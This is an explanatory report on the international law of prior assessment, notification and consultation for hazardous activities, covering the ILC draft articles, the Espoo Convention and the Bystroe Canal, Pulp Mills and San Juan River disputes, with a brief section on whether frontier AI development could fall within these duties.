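# Prior Assessment, Notification and Consultation for Activities That Endanger Other States

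## What states owe each other before a dangerous activity begins

A state may permit dangerous industry on its own territory, but international law attaches conditions if an accident could injure people in another country. Before giving permission, the government must study the risk, warn the states that could be harmed, wait for their reply and consult them if they ask. It does not need their consent. The fullest general statement of these duties is the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001, "the ILC articles"), which is not a treaty. The Commission is a UN body of legal experts who write down existing international law and propose ways to develop it.

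Suppose that a government wants to let a utility build a nuclear reactor on a river, twenty kilometres upstream of the border. That government is the State of origin, meaning the state in whose territory, or under whose jurisdiction or control, the risky activity takes place. The country downstream is an affected state. The label covers any state that the activity is likely to affect, whether or not harm has yet occurred or the two share a border, so a third country under the prevailing wind could qualify as well. Following the text in the Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001), the government would proceed in this order:

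1. Screening. Officials decide whether the reactor carries a risk of significant transboundary harm, which means harm in another state that is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. A small chance of disaster is enough. The utility cannot dodge the question by starting work, because the state must make any such activity subject to its prior authorisation (article 6).
2. Assessment. Before deciding, the government obtains an impact assessment, a study of what the reactor could do to people, property and the environment across the border (article 7).
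3. Notification. If the study indicates a risk, the government sends the affected state a timely warning, with the assessment and the technical data behind it (article 8).
4. Waiting. It then takes no decision on authorisation until the affected state replies, for up to six months. Lawyers call such a pause a standstill.
5. Consultation. If either government asks, the two agree on a time frame and look for preventive measures that strike an equitable balance between their interests (articles 9 and 10).
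6. Decision. Should the talks fail, the State of origin may still license the reactor, though it has to take the other state's interests into account. The affected state has no veto.
7. Monitoring. While the reactor runs, the two states go on exchanging safety information (article 12). The State of origin also prepares emergency plans and reports any emergency without delay (articles 16 and 17).

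A state that learns of a neighbour's planned reactor from the newspapers can start the notification process itself by sending the neighbour a request with documented reasons (article 11).

### The duty to prevent harm

All seven steps are ways of carrying out a single obligation in article 3. The State of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent significant transboundary harm or, at any event, to minimise the risk of it. According to the International Law Commission, prevention comes first, and a state may turn to reducing the risk only where it cannot fully prevent the harm.

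Article 3 imposes a duty of due diligence, so the test is the State's conduct and not whether harm occurs. The risk of a reactor accident can never be eliminated. If article 3 required States to prevent all harm, every accident with foreign victims would put the State of origin in breach, however careful it had been. Under the Commission's text, a State that regulated its reactor well is not in breach even if an accident occurs. Who should then pay the victims is a separate question, governed by the law of liability.

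A state is expected to take the care expected of "a good Government". Such a government finds out the relevant facts in time, passes laws and has an administration able to enforce them. If a private company runs a reactor, the state need not involve itself in operations, but it must set up a regulatory framework and apply it. More hazardous activities require more care, and ultrahazardous ones require much more. This care may also include precautions against serious or irreversible damage before the science is certain. A poor state may do less than a rich one, but poverty does not release it from the duty.

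The Commission's commentary suggests that a government cannot excuse itself by pleading that its own law gave it no power to refuse the reactor. It relies on the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872, in which the United States claimed against Britain over Confederate warships built in British shipyards. Britain defined due diligence as the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic concerns. The tribunal found this too narrow because it overlooked a state's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. After chemicals from the Sandoz company polluted the Rhine in 1986, Switzerland acknowledged that it had failed in due diligence by not regulating its pharmaceutical industry adequately.

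A state is also not responsible for what nobody could have foreseen. But its own ignorance does not necessarily excuse it, because the test is what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, and the state has a continuing duty to look for activities that may endanger other states. An activity's foreseeable risks can change over time. An earthquake may make a safe reservoir dangerous, and new scientific knowledge may reveal a weakness in a structure that engineers had thought sound.

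The due diligence standard is flexible, and some of the Commission's own members disliked that. Pemmaraju (2023), who prepared the Commission's drafts on the topic as its Special Rapporteur, recounts the debate in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities*. James Crawford and Bruno Simma wanted the duty to be as specific as possible, while Russia, Switzerland, Italy and several other governments held that what due diligence requires can be determined only for a particular activity.

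The procedural steps partly resolve this dispute, because an affected state will struggle to prove that a foreign regulator was careless but can easily prove that it received no warning. In the *Pulp Mills* case, decided in 2010 by the International Court of Justice, the UN's principal court, Argentina complained that Uruguay had authorised pulp mills on their shared river without first going through the joint commission their 1975 treaty had created. Pemmaraju reports that the Court found Uruguay had broken its procedural obligations but no substantive ones, and held that declaring the breach was a sufficient remedy. The case suggests that procedural obligations are easier to enforce than the standard of care, but that a state may face little consequence for breaking them.

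### Treaty, custom and non-binding text

How much of the seven-step procedure binds the reactor's government depends on where each rule comes from. A treaty binds the states that have joined it. A rule of customary international law binds states even without a treaty, because states generally follow it and regard it as law. A text like the ILC articles is not itself binding, but a court may accept one of its provisions as an accurate record of custom, in which case the rule binds states as custom.

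The ILC articles contain both binding law and guidance. The duty of prevention is the most clearly binding. The Trail Smelter tribunal held Canada responsible for keeping a smelter's fumes from damaging the State of Washington, and the International Court of Justice confirmed much later, in its 1996 advisory opinion on nuclear weapons, that the principle is now part of general international law. The six-month limit in article 8 is among the least settled, because it is hard to argue that state practice has converged on that exact period. A government with no treaty obligation that stopped waiting after four months would therefore be departing from guidance but not necessarily breaking the law.

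### From 1978 to the nineteen articles

The Commission had worked since 1955 on State responsibility, the law on what follows when a state commits a wrongful act. That work did not cover harm to people abroad from activities that were lawful and carefully run. In 1978 the Commission therefore opened a separate topic, titled "international liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law".

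The ILC's first Special Rapporteur on the topic, Robert Quentin-Baxter, wanted rules that would regulate dangerous activities without banning them. Article 1 reflects that aim by limiting the ILC articles to activities that international law does not prohibit. This limit helps the affected state, which can demand an assessment of a reactor, for example, without having to argue that the reactor is illegal. A State of origin that skips the required steps may incur responsibility for doing so, but operating the reactor does not become a prohibited activity.

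Progress was slow, largely because prevention and compensation were handled together. Pemmaraju describes several of the resulting difficulties. Quentin-Baxter's outline said that the affected state did not gain a right of action just because the state of origin had neglected a step. His successor, Julio Barboza, removed that sentence, but he would have allowed redress only if the neglect had led to harm. Members also disagreed about whether a state should answer for risks that it did not really control. Developing countries had in mind the gas disaster at Bhopal, where an American company, Union Carbide, controlled the plant and India bore the consequences. In 1989 Barboza proposed that a state should have obligations only if it knew, or had means of knowing, of the activity. He later changed this to a presumption that the state did know, but developing countries were still not satisfied.

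In 1992 the Commission separated prevention from liability and decided to finish prevention first. Pemmaraju took over as Special Rapporteur in 1997, and the Commission adopted a first version of the articles in 1998 and completed all nineteen, with commentaries, in 2001. Many members had opposed any compulsory settlement of disputes, so article 19 is a modest compromise. If two states cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either may insist on an impartial fact-finding commission. Both must consider the fact-finding report in good faith but need not accept it. The Commission finished its work on liability in 2006 with a set of principles on the allocation of loss, which, like the articles on prevention, are not a treaty.

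### What the General Assembly has done with them

The Commission recommended that states turn the articles on prevention into a convention. The UN General Assembly took note of them instead, and has returned to the subject every three years since 2007 without settling it. *Sixth Committee Speakers Remain Undecided about Best Use of Draft Texts*, a United Nations summary of the October 2022 debate in the Assembly's legal committee, shows how much governments disagreed. Egypt, Mexico and Sierra Leone wanted binding rules, and Sierra Leone's delegate mentioned the committee's reputation as a graveyard for the Commission's work. The United States insisted that the articles are non-binding standards, and Türkiye preferred to keep them that way for flexibility. New Zealand, speaking also for Australia and Canada, saw little to gain from a convention because courts and governments already use the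 text as it stands.

New Zealand's argument is reasonable as long as the State of origin is willing to follow guidance. If it is not, the affected state has to show that the rule it relies on is customary law, which requires expensive litigation that a treaty would avoid. Algeria made the related point that the drafts cannot create obligations without a binding convention.

The debate led to the UN General Assembly's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* (2022), a resolution adopted without a vote on 7 December 2022. The Assembly again commended the articles to governments, invited further comments, including on a possible convention, and put the item on the provisional agenda of its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027. The Assembly's *Allocation of agenda items to the Sixth Committee* (2025), which lists the committee's business for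 the session that began that September, does not include the subject, so a decision before 2027 looks unlikely.

### The Espoo Convention

A group of mostly European states had meanwhile made much of the same procedure binding on themselves through the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context, a UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) treaty known as the Espoo Convention after the Finnish city. According to the Nuclear Energy Agency's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context (Espoo Convention)*, states adopted the treaty on 25 February 1991, it entered into force on 10 September 1997, and it has 45 parties, including the European Union. Eighteen of the parties have a nuclear power plant in operation.

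Several of the largest states are not parties to the Espoo Convention. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* lists the United States, Russia and Iceland as signatories that never ratified, and it does not list China, India or Türkiye. The convention would cover the imagined reactor if it were Finnish and stood opposite the Swedish coast, but if it were Russian and stood near the Finnish border, Finland would have to rely on custom or on some other treaty.

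When Canada ratified the Espoo Convention in 1998, it excluded proposed activities outside the federal government's legislative powers over environmental assessment, which leaves out those under provincial authority. Eight European states objected, several arguing that the wording made it unclear how far Canada was bound. Canada replied in 2000 that it would not accept treaty relations without this exclusion.

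UNECE's *Amendment to the Espoo Convention*, which the parties agreed in 2001, would open the treaty to any UN member, subject to the existing parties' approval. The parties cannot consider a request to join until this provision has taken effect for a defined group of them. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Amendment to the Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* records 40 ratifications, the latest by North Macedonia in September 2025. The five parties that have not ratified include the United Kingdom and Armenia.

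### The same question for frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training is the computation that produces a model, and deployment is putting it to use, inside or outside the company that made it. The question of prior warning arises because one government may allow a company to train or deploy a model whose failure or misuse could injure people in many countries, while their governments have no say in the decision.

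The International Law Commission's articles do not exclude AI by name. The Commission considered attaching a list of covered activities but decided against it, partly because technology changes so fast that any list would soon be outdated. But article 1 covers only harm that an activity causes through its "physical consequences", a phrase the Commission chose to exclude the effects of monetary and socio-economic policy. A reactor clearly meets that condition, but it is much less clear whether a computer program does.

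## Deciding whether an activity triggers the duties

The procedure begins with screening, in which the State of origin decides whether a project carries a risk of significant transboundary harm. The later steps depend on this decision. If the State finds no such risk, it will see no need to notify its neighbours, who may learn of the project only when building starts. Because the State is judging its own project, it has an obvious interest in finding no risk.

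Under article 1 of the ILC articles, an activity must meet four conditions to trigger the duties. International law must not prohibit it, it must fall under some state's jurisdiction or control, it must involve a risk of causing significant transboundary harm, and the harm must result from its physical consequences.

### Whose activity it is

The first condition should seldom cause trouble at this stage. An affected state can demand an assessment without conceding that the project is lawful, and the International Law Commission leaves the state free to argue later that international law prohibits the project.

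A state usually owes the duties for activities within its territory, and its jurisdiction prevails if another state claims authority over the same activity. When a foreign ship is exercising its right of innocent passage through coastal waters, however, the duties fall on the state whose flag it flies. On the high seas and in outer space, where no state has territory, jurisdiction depends on some other link, most commonly a ship's flag.

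The term "control" extends the duties to a government that runs territory it has no legal right to govern. The Commission relied on the International Court of Justice's advisory opinion on Namibia, which South Africa kept administering after losing its title to the territory. The Court held that a state's liability for acts affecting other states rests on physical control of a territory, not on sovereignty. An occupying power that licenses a chemical works must therefore give the warning itself rather than leave it to the government it has displaced.

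The harm has to affect another state, but it can occur outside that state's territory, as when an oil spill fouls its drilling platform on the high seas. A leak that poisons only the State of origin's own citizens would not qualify, even if it killed many of them.

### How bad and how likely

Under the Commission's test, significant harm must have a real detrimental effect on something such as human health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment, and the effect must be measurable by objective standards. States have to tolerate harm below that level. Tribunals in two older arbitrations used stronger language. The Trail Smelter tribunal wrote of "serious" consequences, and the tribunal in Lake Lanoux, a dispute between France and Spain over diverted water, used a similar word. A neighbour that relies on the ILC articles therefore does not have to show harm that severe.

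The Commission admits that "significant" is ambiguous and that applying it takes a value judgement as well as facts. What counts as significant can also change with time. If two governments once regarded a marsh on their border as wasteland but now protect it as a habitat, draining it could count as significant harm today, though it would not have fifty years ago.

Article 2(a) then deals with probability. It covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disastrous harm. The threshold is the "combined effect" of how probable an accident is and how much injury it would do, a formula that the Commission took from a 1990 UNECE code of conduct on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes. Three projects with invented figures show how it works:

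| Project | Chance of harm abroad | Size of the harm | Chance × harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tannery on a shared river | 50% | $20 million | $10 million |
| Nuclear reactor | 1 in 100,000 each year | $500 billion | $5 million each year |
| Small fuel depot | 1 in 100,000 | $20 million | $200 |

The tannery qualifies because it is as likely as not to cause significant harm. The reactor qualifies because an accident would be a disaster, even though the chance of one over forty years of operation is only about 1 in 2,500. The depot does not qualify, although an accident there would harm the neighbour exactly as much as the tannery's pollution. The Commission excludes activities with a very low probability of causing harm that is merely significant, because it reasoned that the duties would otherwise apply to virtually everything.

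The last column is only an illustration. The Commission does not tell governments to multiply probability by damage, and the law sets no number for either one or for their product. A 1% chance of $300 million in damage is neither a high probability nor obviously a disaster. The Commission says the word "includes" in article 2(a) indicates a spectrum that contains the two named cases, so a project with this risk could well be covered. But two honest governments might disagree, and the text gives no way to tell which is right.

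### Physical consequences

The fourth condition requires that the activity itself have a physical quality and that the harm result from that quality. Physical injury to someone abroad is not enough on its own. The Commission's example is a stockpile of weapons, which falls within the articles because the weapons may explode or catch fire where they are stored. Their possible use in a later war does not bring the stockpile within the articles, because storing a weapon does not entail that anyone will fire it. This distinction is easy to apply to explosives but harder to apply to anything whose danger depends on what people later do with it, including AI models.

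### Risks that appear later

A negative answer at the screening stage is provisional, because what a properly informed observer could know changes over time and the State must keep checking for risk. Article 6 also specifies some changes that require the State to reconsider. The State of origin must require a new authorisation for any major change that may increase the risk of an activity already within the articles, or alter the nature of that risk. The Commission's examples are extra production capacity, the large-scale use of new technology in an existing plant, and the re-routing of motorways and airport runways. The State must also require authorisation for a change that makes a harmless activity dangerous, such as filling an ordinary warehouse with explosives.

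Once a State adopts the articles, it must review the permits it has already issued, so older plants are not permanently exempt. The Commission thought it unreasonable to demand immediate compliance, so operators may have a suitable period to comply, and the State of origin decides whether a plant shuts down or keeps running in the meantime. This is generous to the State of origin, because a plant that turns out to be dangerous may go on operating, and exposing the neighbours to harm, for as long as its owner's application is pending.

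### A list or an open definition

The Espoo Convention sets a narrower test. A project must be listed in Appendix I and be "likely" to cause a significant adverse impact across a border. The list includes oil refineries, thermal power stations and plants that produce enriched nuclear fuel.

With a list, a company planning a refinery knows from the start that the convention may apply, and a worried neighbour does not have to prove that refineries as a class are dangerous. But states can still dispute what the list covers. In April 2023 Belarus complained that Poland was breaching the convention with a border wall through the Białowieża Forest, a World Heritage site that the two countries share. Belarus was worried about the forest's ecosystems. The complaint went to the Implementation Committee, a body of eight parties that reviews compliance. Poland replied that the convention did not cover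 the wall and that national security took precedence in any case. According to UNECE's *Report of the Implementation Committee on its fifty-seventh session* (2023), the committee asked both governments how they defined "deforestation" and "large area", the terms on which coverage might depend. Its first questions to Belarus also concerned procedure.

Article 2(5) of the convention lets the states concerned discuss whether an unlisted project is likely to cause significant harm abroad and, if so, treat it as though it were on the list. Hungary wanted such a discussion about the Muzhiyevo goldmine, which Ukraine was considering reopening near their border. The committee found no evidence that Ukraine had entered into one and concluded that this was itself non-compliance. It added that the mine might be on the list anyway.

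The Commission preferred an open definition to a list of activities because the danger of most activities depends on how, where and for what purpose people carry them out. A refinery in the middle of a large country may threaten nobody abroad, and a list could omit a type of factory that its drafters never thought of but that may threaten a whole river. The Commission made an exception for a few ultrahazardous activities, mostly ones with their own special rules, such as nuclear power and space flight. Without a list, an affected State has no entry to point to and must argue about the risk itself, often needing data that only the State of origin holds. The Commission's text leaves neighbours free to agree on a list between themselves if they want more certainty.

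The committee reads the word "likely" broadly, although it looks like a second restriction. People would not ordinarily call an accident with a chance of 1 in 100,000 likely, and parties to the convention have disputed whether severe reactor accidents count. In the committee's opinion, "notification is necessary unless a significant adverse transboundary impact can be excluded", a position it bases on the precautionary principle, the idea that governments should act against serious harm before the science is certain. It took the same approach to a tourist complex planned in Ukraine's Svydovets mountains, 78 kilometres from the nearest border. It thought a significant impact abroad was possible, given the scale of the plans and the river Tisza, which flows on towards Ukraine's neighbours. The project had not gone ahead, and the committee closed the file.

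Taken literally, the committee's test is broader than the Commission's. Nobody can entirely exclude an accident at the small fuel depot in the table. If the convention listed depots of that size, the neighbours would therefore be entitled to a warning that the ILC articles do not require. A party that finds this excessive can object that the treaty's word is "likely" and that the committee is not a court.

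### The Bystroe Canal

When states disagree about whether an activity meets the threshold, the ILC articles provide only the general fact-finding commission of article 19. The Espoo Convention has a specific procedure in article 3(7) and Appendix IV. If the states concerned cannot agree whether a project is likely to have a significant adverse impact across the border, any of them may submit the question to an inquiry commission of three experts, who give an opinion based on accepted scientific principles. The commission advises only on that question and does not decide whether the project may proceed.

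Romania used the procedure against Ukraine in a dispute over the Danube Delta. Ukraine's own channels through the delta had silted up after the Soviet Union collapsed, so large ships could no longer use them, and the remaining routes to the Black Sea ran through Romania. A US diplomatic cable in Scoop's *Cablegate* explains that Ukraine wanted a deep-water route under its own control, which would also reduce the cost of transit. Most of the delta is in Romania, and it has been a World Heritage site since 1991.

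*International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* compares the canal with an earlier dispute over dams on the Danube. It reports that Ukraine told Romania of the project in 2002 but did not supply the information the convention requires, and completed the impact assessment only after work had begun. EPL, a Ukrainian environmental law group, complained to the convention's secretariat in 2003, before construction, but the Implementation Committee had no mandate to act on information from private groups about a particular case. The study dates the completion of the first phase to 2004, the year Romania made its own complaint.

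The inquiry commission answered the scientific question in its July 2006 report. It found unanimously that the first phase was likely to have a significant adverse impact across the border and that the second phase would have a greater one. Another US cable, published by Scoop, lists the main effects: the loss of floodplain where fish spawn and birds nest, more suspended sediment harming fish downstream, and muddier water where dredgers dumped their spoil in the Black Sea. The cable describes the commission's members as Ukrainian, Romanian and independent experts, which makes their unanimity more impressive.

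Romanian officials expected Ukraine to comply. But on 4 November 2006 a dredger returned to clear parts of the first-phase channel that had silted up again, according to *Work resumes on Bystroe Canal* (2006) by the ICPDR, the Danube states' river commission. Romania complained again in January 2007, and that December Ukraine made its final decision to proceed with the second phase.

In May 2008 the Meeting of the Parties, the convention's governing body, declared that Ukraine was not complying with the convention. It resolved to issue a formal caution unless Ukraine stopped the works, repealed the December decision and took steps to comply. Ukraine did not meet these conditions, and the caution took effect on 31 October 2008. Full-scale work on the second phase began in 2010. The caution was still in force when the parties met in December 2020. EPL quotes their request that Ukraine bring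 the canal into full compliance "without delay".

*International Courts versus Compliance Mechanisms* credits the treaty bodies with one lasting result, Ukraine's reform of its impact assessment law, which began with a new statute in 2016. However, it notes that no international proceeding prevented Ukraine from completing the canal, and it cites the view that Ukraine drew out the procedures to present everyone with a fait accompli. Whatever Ukraine intended, the timing did not help Romania, which got an authoritative answer to the screening question about two years after the first phase was finished.

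The two governments eventually signed a bilateral agreement in November 2022. In May 2023 Ukraine sent Romania an impact assessment for a new version of the project, and Romania consulted its public on it. The Implementation Committee still considered Ukraine non-compliant that September, though it acknowledged that the war made the convention hard to carry out. In December Ukraine declared that it had done what was necessary to end the original project, and Romania's environment ministry announced that work on the channel could continue, subject to environmental safeguards, according to Romania Insider's *Ukraine, Romania settle dispute over Bystroye channel in Danube Delta* (2023).

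A settlement between two governments does not by itself lift a caution that all the parties issued. The EU's statements in the Council of the European Union's *Espoo Convention* (2024) record that the parties could not finish their business at their meeting that December, and that they still had no consensus on the decisions before them when it resumed a year later.

The dispute over the river also continues. Bejan (2026), in *Canalul ucrainean Bâstroe, un vechi subiect tensionat între România și Ucraina*, describes the canal as a public issue again in Romania, but also points out that Romanian engineering since the nineteenth century has cut the flow through the Chilia branch, on the Ukrainian side of the delta, from 60% to 40%. Meanwhile, ships are using the canal. In August 2026, when the port of Odesa was almost empty after Russian attacks, some of the vessels anchored off the delta were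 waiting to enter through Bystroe, according to Digi24's *Trafic îngreunat la intrarea pe Dunăre*.

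## Carrying out the impact assessment

Once a government accepts that a project may cause significant harm abroad, Article 7 of the International Law Commission's articles requires it to base any decision about authorising the project on an assessment of the possible transboundary harm. The Commission expects the State of origin to use the assessment to decide which preventive measures to demand. The affected State uses the same assessment to judge its own exposure, so one that covers only domestic effects is useless to it.

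### Who does it, and when

The Commission lets each state decide who carries out the assessment, and notes that the operator seeking the permit normally does so under the state's guidelines. This creates a conflict of interest, since a utility that hopes to build a reactor also assesses its dangers. As a safeguard, the state should designate an authority, which need not be a government body, to evaluate the study on its behalf, and should accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions. For example, if the nuclear regulator approves a study that ignores a downstream country's drinking water, the government cannot put all the blame on the utility.

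The assessment must come before the authorisation. Domestic law determines its detailed content, but the Commission requires it at least to relate the risk to the harm that could follow and to evaluate the effects on people, property and the environment in other states.

The requirement to carry out an impact assessment began in national law. The United States introduced it in the 1970s, Canada and Europe followed, and a European Community directive set minimum requirements for member states in 1985. By the mid-1990s, about 70 developing countries had some form of impact assessment legislation. When the International Court of Justice later held that states must assess projects even without a treaty, it could rely on a practice that most governments already followed at home.

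### The nine items in Appendix II

The Espoo Convention is much more specific than article 7. Under its Appendix II, the assessment must contain at least:

1. a description of the activity and its purpose;
2. where appropriate, reasonable alternatives, such as another location or technology, and also the option of doing nothing;
3. the environment that the activity and its alternatives are likely to affect significantly;
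4. the possible impact of the activity and its alternatives, with an estimate of how significant it is;
5. measures to keep the damage to a minimum;
6. the methods of prediction, the assumptions behind them and the data used;
7. gaps in knowledge and uncertainties that came up during the work;
8. where appropriate, an outline of monitoring and management programmes and any plans for analysis after the project;
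9. a summary for non-specialists, with maps and graphs as appropriate.

The alternatives in an impact assessment determine what the two states can discuss later. If the reactor study compares three sites, the neighbour can argue for the one farthest from the border, but if it describes only one site, the neighbour can only ask for better filters.

The items on methods and gaps let the neighbour's scientists check the result. Suppose the utility calculates that a dangerous dose of radiation would reach the neighbour's capital once in a million years. That figure depends on assumptions about the wind, how much radioactive material escapes and how quickly operators respond. If the utility discloses these assumptions, foreign experts can change one and see how much the figure changes. They also need to know about gaps in the data, such as a lack of river measurements from drought years.

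The list does not guarantee a good study. States can disagree about what "reasonable" and "where appropriate" require, and a careless author could address uncertainty in only a paragraph. But if a state omits an item altogether, its neighbour can object to that specific omission.

### Pulp Mills

The River Uruguay forms part of the border between Argentina and Uruguay, whose 1975 treaty created a joint commission for the river. In the early 2000s two companies, ENCE from Spain and Botnia from Finland, planned pulp mills a few kilometres apart near the Uruguayan town of Fray Bentos. Uruguay gave ENCE an initial environmental authorisation in October 2003. It gave Botnia one in February 2005, three days after its environmental directorate completed its own study of the project.

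Argentina sued Uruguay in May 2006. ENCE abandoned its site that September, but Botnia's mill began operating in November 2007. *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (Payne, 2010) describes the mill as one of the largest in the world. The court gave its judgment in April 2010. Uruguay's failures over notification and waiting belong to the next stage of the procedure.

Both governments accepted that the Botnia project had needed an impact assessment, but disagreed about what it should have contained. Argentina relied on the Espoo Convention and on guidelines from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP). Uruguay argued that each state could decide the content for itself, provided it assessed possible harm to the people, property and environment of other states. The assessment could leave out remote or purely speculative risks, in Uruguay's view.

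The International Court of Justice held in *Case Concerning Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010) that an assessment is now "a requirement under general international law" where a proposed industrial activity may have a significant adverse impact across a border, particularly on a shared resource. The Court was interpreting the two states' 1975 treaty on the river, and it reasoned that the treaty's duty to protect the river had to be read in light of a practice that states had widely accepted, although it did not list examples. It added that a state planning works that could affect the river would not be exercising due diligence if it did not assess them.

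The Court largely agreed with Uruguay about what an assessment must contain. Neither country had joined the Espoo Convention, and the UNEP guidelines were not binding, though the 1975 treaty obliged both governments to take them into account. General international law did not specify the contents either. Each state was to decide them in its legislation or when authorising the project, considering the project's size, its likely damage and the need for due diligence in the assessment.

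The Court did require a state to carry out the assessment before the project's "implementation" and, where necessary, to monitor the effects throughout the project's life. This wording is looser than article 7's. Read literally, it would let a government issue the permit first and do the study later, as long as construction had not begun. Refusing the project is much harder once a permit has been issued.

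Argentina also complained that Uruguay had not properly considered other sites. The Court found that Botnia had evaluated four locations in 2003 and rejected three of them because of a shortage of fresh water, an important bird habitat, nearby homes and cultural sites, or a lack of infrastructure. The Court took this from a September 2006 study for the International Finance Corporation, the World Bank's private-sector lender, which was helping to finance the mill. That study appeared nineteen months after the authorisation, though the comparison itself may have been sound.

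The judges were no more demanding about scientific method. Argentina had measured the river's speed and direction at ten depths for about a year and built a three-dimensional model, while Botnia's assessment used a two-dimensional one. Both sides agreed that the river often flows backwards at Fray Bentos, but they disagreed about what this meant for the mill's waste. The Court saw no need to choose between the models because Argentina had not shown that the discharges exceeded the joint commission's water standards. That reasoning relies on how the mill performed once it was running, so it does not establish whether Botnia's prediction was good enough when Uruguay relied on it.

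The last point in dispute was consultation with the affected population. The Court held that none of the instruments Argentina cited, including article 13 of the ILC articles, obliged the two countries to consult the people likely to be affected, but it found that Uruguay had done so anyway. Argentine organisations had attended meetings before the authorisation, and people from both countries had submitted 138 documents at a hearing in Fray Bentos in December 2004. The Court also counted more than 80 interviews that a non-profit organisation conducted for the lender between June and November 2005, although these came too late to influence Uruguay's decision to authorise the mill.

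### The San Juan River

In 2015 the Court had to decide when the duty to assess begins. The San Juan River belongs to Nicaragua, and Costa Rican territory starts at its right bank. Costa Rica objected to Nicaragua's dredging of the lower river, which was meant to improve navigation. Nicaragua objected to Route 1856, a road that Costa Rica was building along the bank. The Court heard the two cases together.

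The International Court of Justice's *Judgment of 16 December 2015* (2015) made clear that the duty covers any proposed activity, industrial or not, that may have a significant adverse impact across a border. It therefore covered both the dredging and the road.

They also confirmed that general international law requires screening. A government may screen with a preliminary assessment, and it needs a full one only if there is a risk of significant transboundary harm.

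Nicaragua had concluded in a 2006 study that the dredging posed no risk of significant harm. Costa Rica argued that the study did not support this conclusion for the Colorado River, the branch that carries water into Costa Rica, and did not examine the wetlands. Costa Rica relied on an April 2011 report by an advisory mission under the Ramsar Convention, the international treaty on wetlands. Nicaragua answered that the report was only a draft. The Court found that the planned dredging carried no risk of significant harm to the river's flow or the wetlands, so Nicaragua did not have to do a full assessment. Nicaragua lost on another point because it had excavated channels on land that the Court held to be Costa Rican.

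Costa Rica could not show that it had made even a preliminary assessment of its road, so the Court examined the risk itself. The road was nearly 160 kilometres long and followed the river for more than 100 of them, in places only a few metres from the water, so any damage to the surrounding land could easily reach Nicaragua. It also ran through one internationally protected wetland and close to another. A full assessment was therefore necessary before construction. Costa Rica's later studies did not replace it, because they examined stretches that it had already built, and the main one came about three years into the work.

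Costa Rica argued that the border dispute had created an emergency that made the road urgent, and that its own law exempted such works from assessment. The Court replied that domestic law may determine what an assessment contains but not whether international law requires one. It left open whether a real emergency could excuse or postpone the study, because Costa Rica had not proved that it faced one. The road would take years to complete and reached only part of the area it was supposed to help evacuate. The government had declared the emergency only after work began.

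According to the Court's press release on *Certain Activities carried out by Nicaragua in the Border Area* (2015), Costa Rica violated its duty to assess the road's environmental impact but breached no substantive environmental obligation. *Pulp Mills* had the same split result.

The ruling on the dredging is harder to reconcile with the purpose of assessment. The Court had expert evidence from both sides that Nicaragua did not have when it planned the work. John Dugard, a judge chosen by Costa Rica, dissented. He worried that states would argue afterwards that they had never needed to study the risk because no harm had appeared. Nicaragua had at least done a study in 2006, and Costa Rica's experience with the road suggests that a state that cannot produce a study will find this argument harder to make. But a government that is confident no harm will appear may still be tempted to skip the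 assessment.

### Areas that belong to no state

All these disputes concerned harm to a neighbour's territory. In February 2011 the Seabed Disputes Chamber, part of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, considered mining on the deep ocean floor, which lies beyond any state's jurisdiction. The International Seabed Authority, which regulates that mining, had asked what obligations a state has when it sponsors a company to do it.

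The Chamber found that the sponsoring state must ensure that the company carries out an environmental impact assessment. This duty follows directly from the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, but the Chamber also considered it a general duty under customary law. It thought that the reasoning in Pulp Mills about harm across a border "may also apply" to harm beyond national jurisdiction, and that the Court's words about shared resources might cover the minerals of the seabed, which the Convention treats as the common heritage of mankind. The customary duty makes little difference for members of the Convention, but matters more for a state outside it, such as the United States, which only custom could bind. International courts have since applied the duty to greenhouse gas emissions in their climate opinions.

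Seabed mining also offers a way to fill the gap that Pulp Mills left over what an assessment should cover. The International Seabed Authority has regulations and recommendations on this, and the Seabed Disputes Chamber noted that they make the general duty more precise. A mining company therefore has less freedom than Botnia had to choose what to leave out.

### Is a duty without minimum content worth much?

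Critics say the Court's approach is too easy to satisfy, because a government can write undemanding rules for itself, obtain a short study that meets them and cite the study if its neighbour sues. In the 2015 cases, Judge Dalveer Bhandari argued in a separate opinion for minimum standards and used the Espoo Convention as a model.

In his separate opinion in *Pulp Mills*, Cançado Trindade complained more broadly that the Court had examined the mill's discharges with "diligence and zeal" but mentioned general principles of law only in passing. This matters for assessment because a court that concentrates on measured pollution has little to measure before a plant opens, when an assessment is supposed to serve its purpose. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, a commentary from the European Society of International Law, treats the 2010 judgment and the seabed opinion as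 attempts to give due diligence clearer content, and finds the 2015 judgment confusing by comparison.

The Court's defenders have a good legal argument. States have agreed on the need for assessments far more widely than on their contents, so custom supports the duty to assess but not a detailed list of what to include. If the Court had required all nine items of Appendix II, it would have bound Argentina and Uruguay to the terms of a treaty that neither had joined. In 2015, Judge Joan Donoghue was similarly wary of turning detailed procedures into custom. A single list would also be poorly suited to projects as different as a pulp mill, a road and a seabed mine.

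Others think the critics underrate what the Court did. McIntyre, in *The World Court's Ongoing Contribution to International Water Law*, values the 2010 judgment for making assessment an essential requirement of custom and for tying notification to due diligence. Maljean-Dubois and Richard (2017), in *The International Court of Justice's Judgement of 20 April 2010*, have reservations about the judgment but welcome its clarifications on assessment and due diligence. Because due diligence requires a state to conduct its assessment with proper care, an affected state can challenge the assessment's quality. An assessment that overlooked an obvious danger could breach that duty even if it met every domestic rule.

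Even Uruguay accepted that a state must at least assess harm to other states. A study that omits this harm should therefore fail under customary law, even without a list of required contents like the Espoo Convention's.

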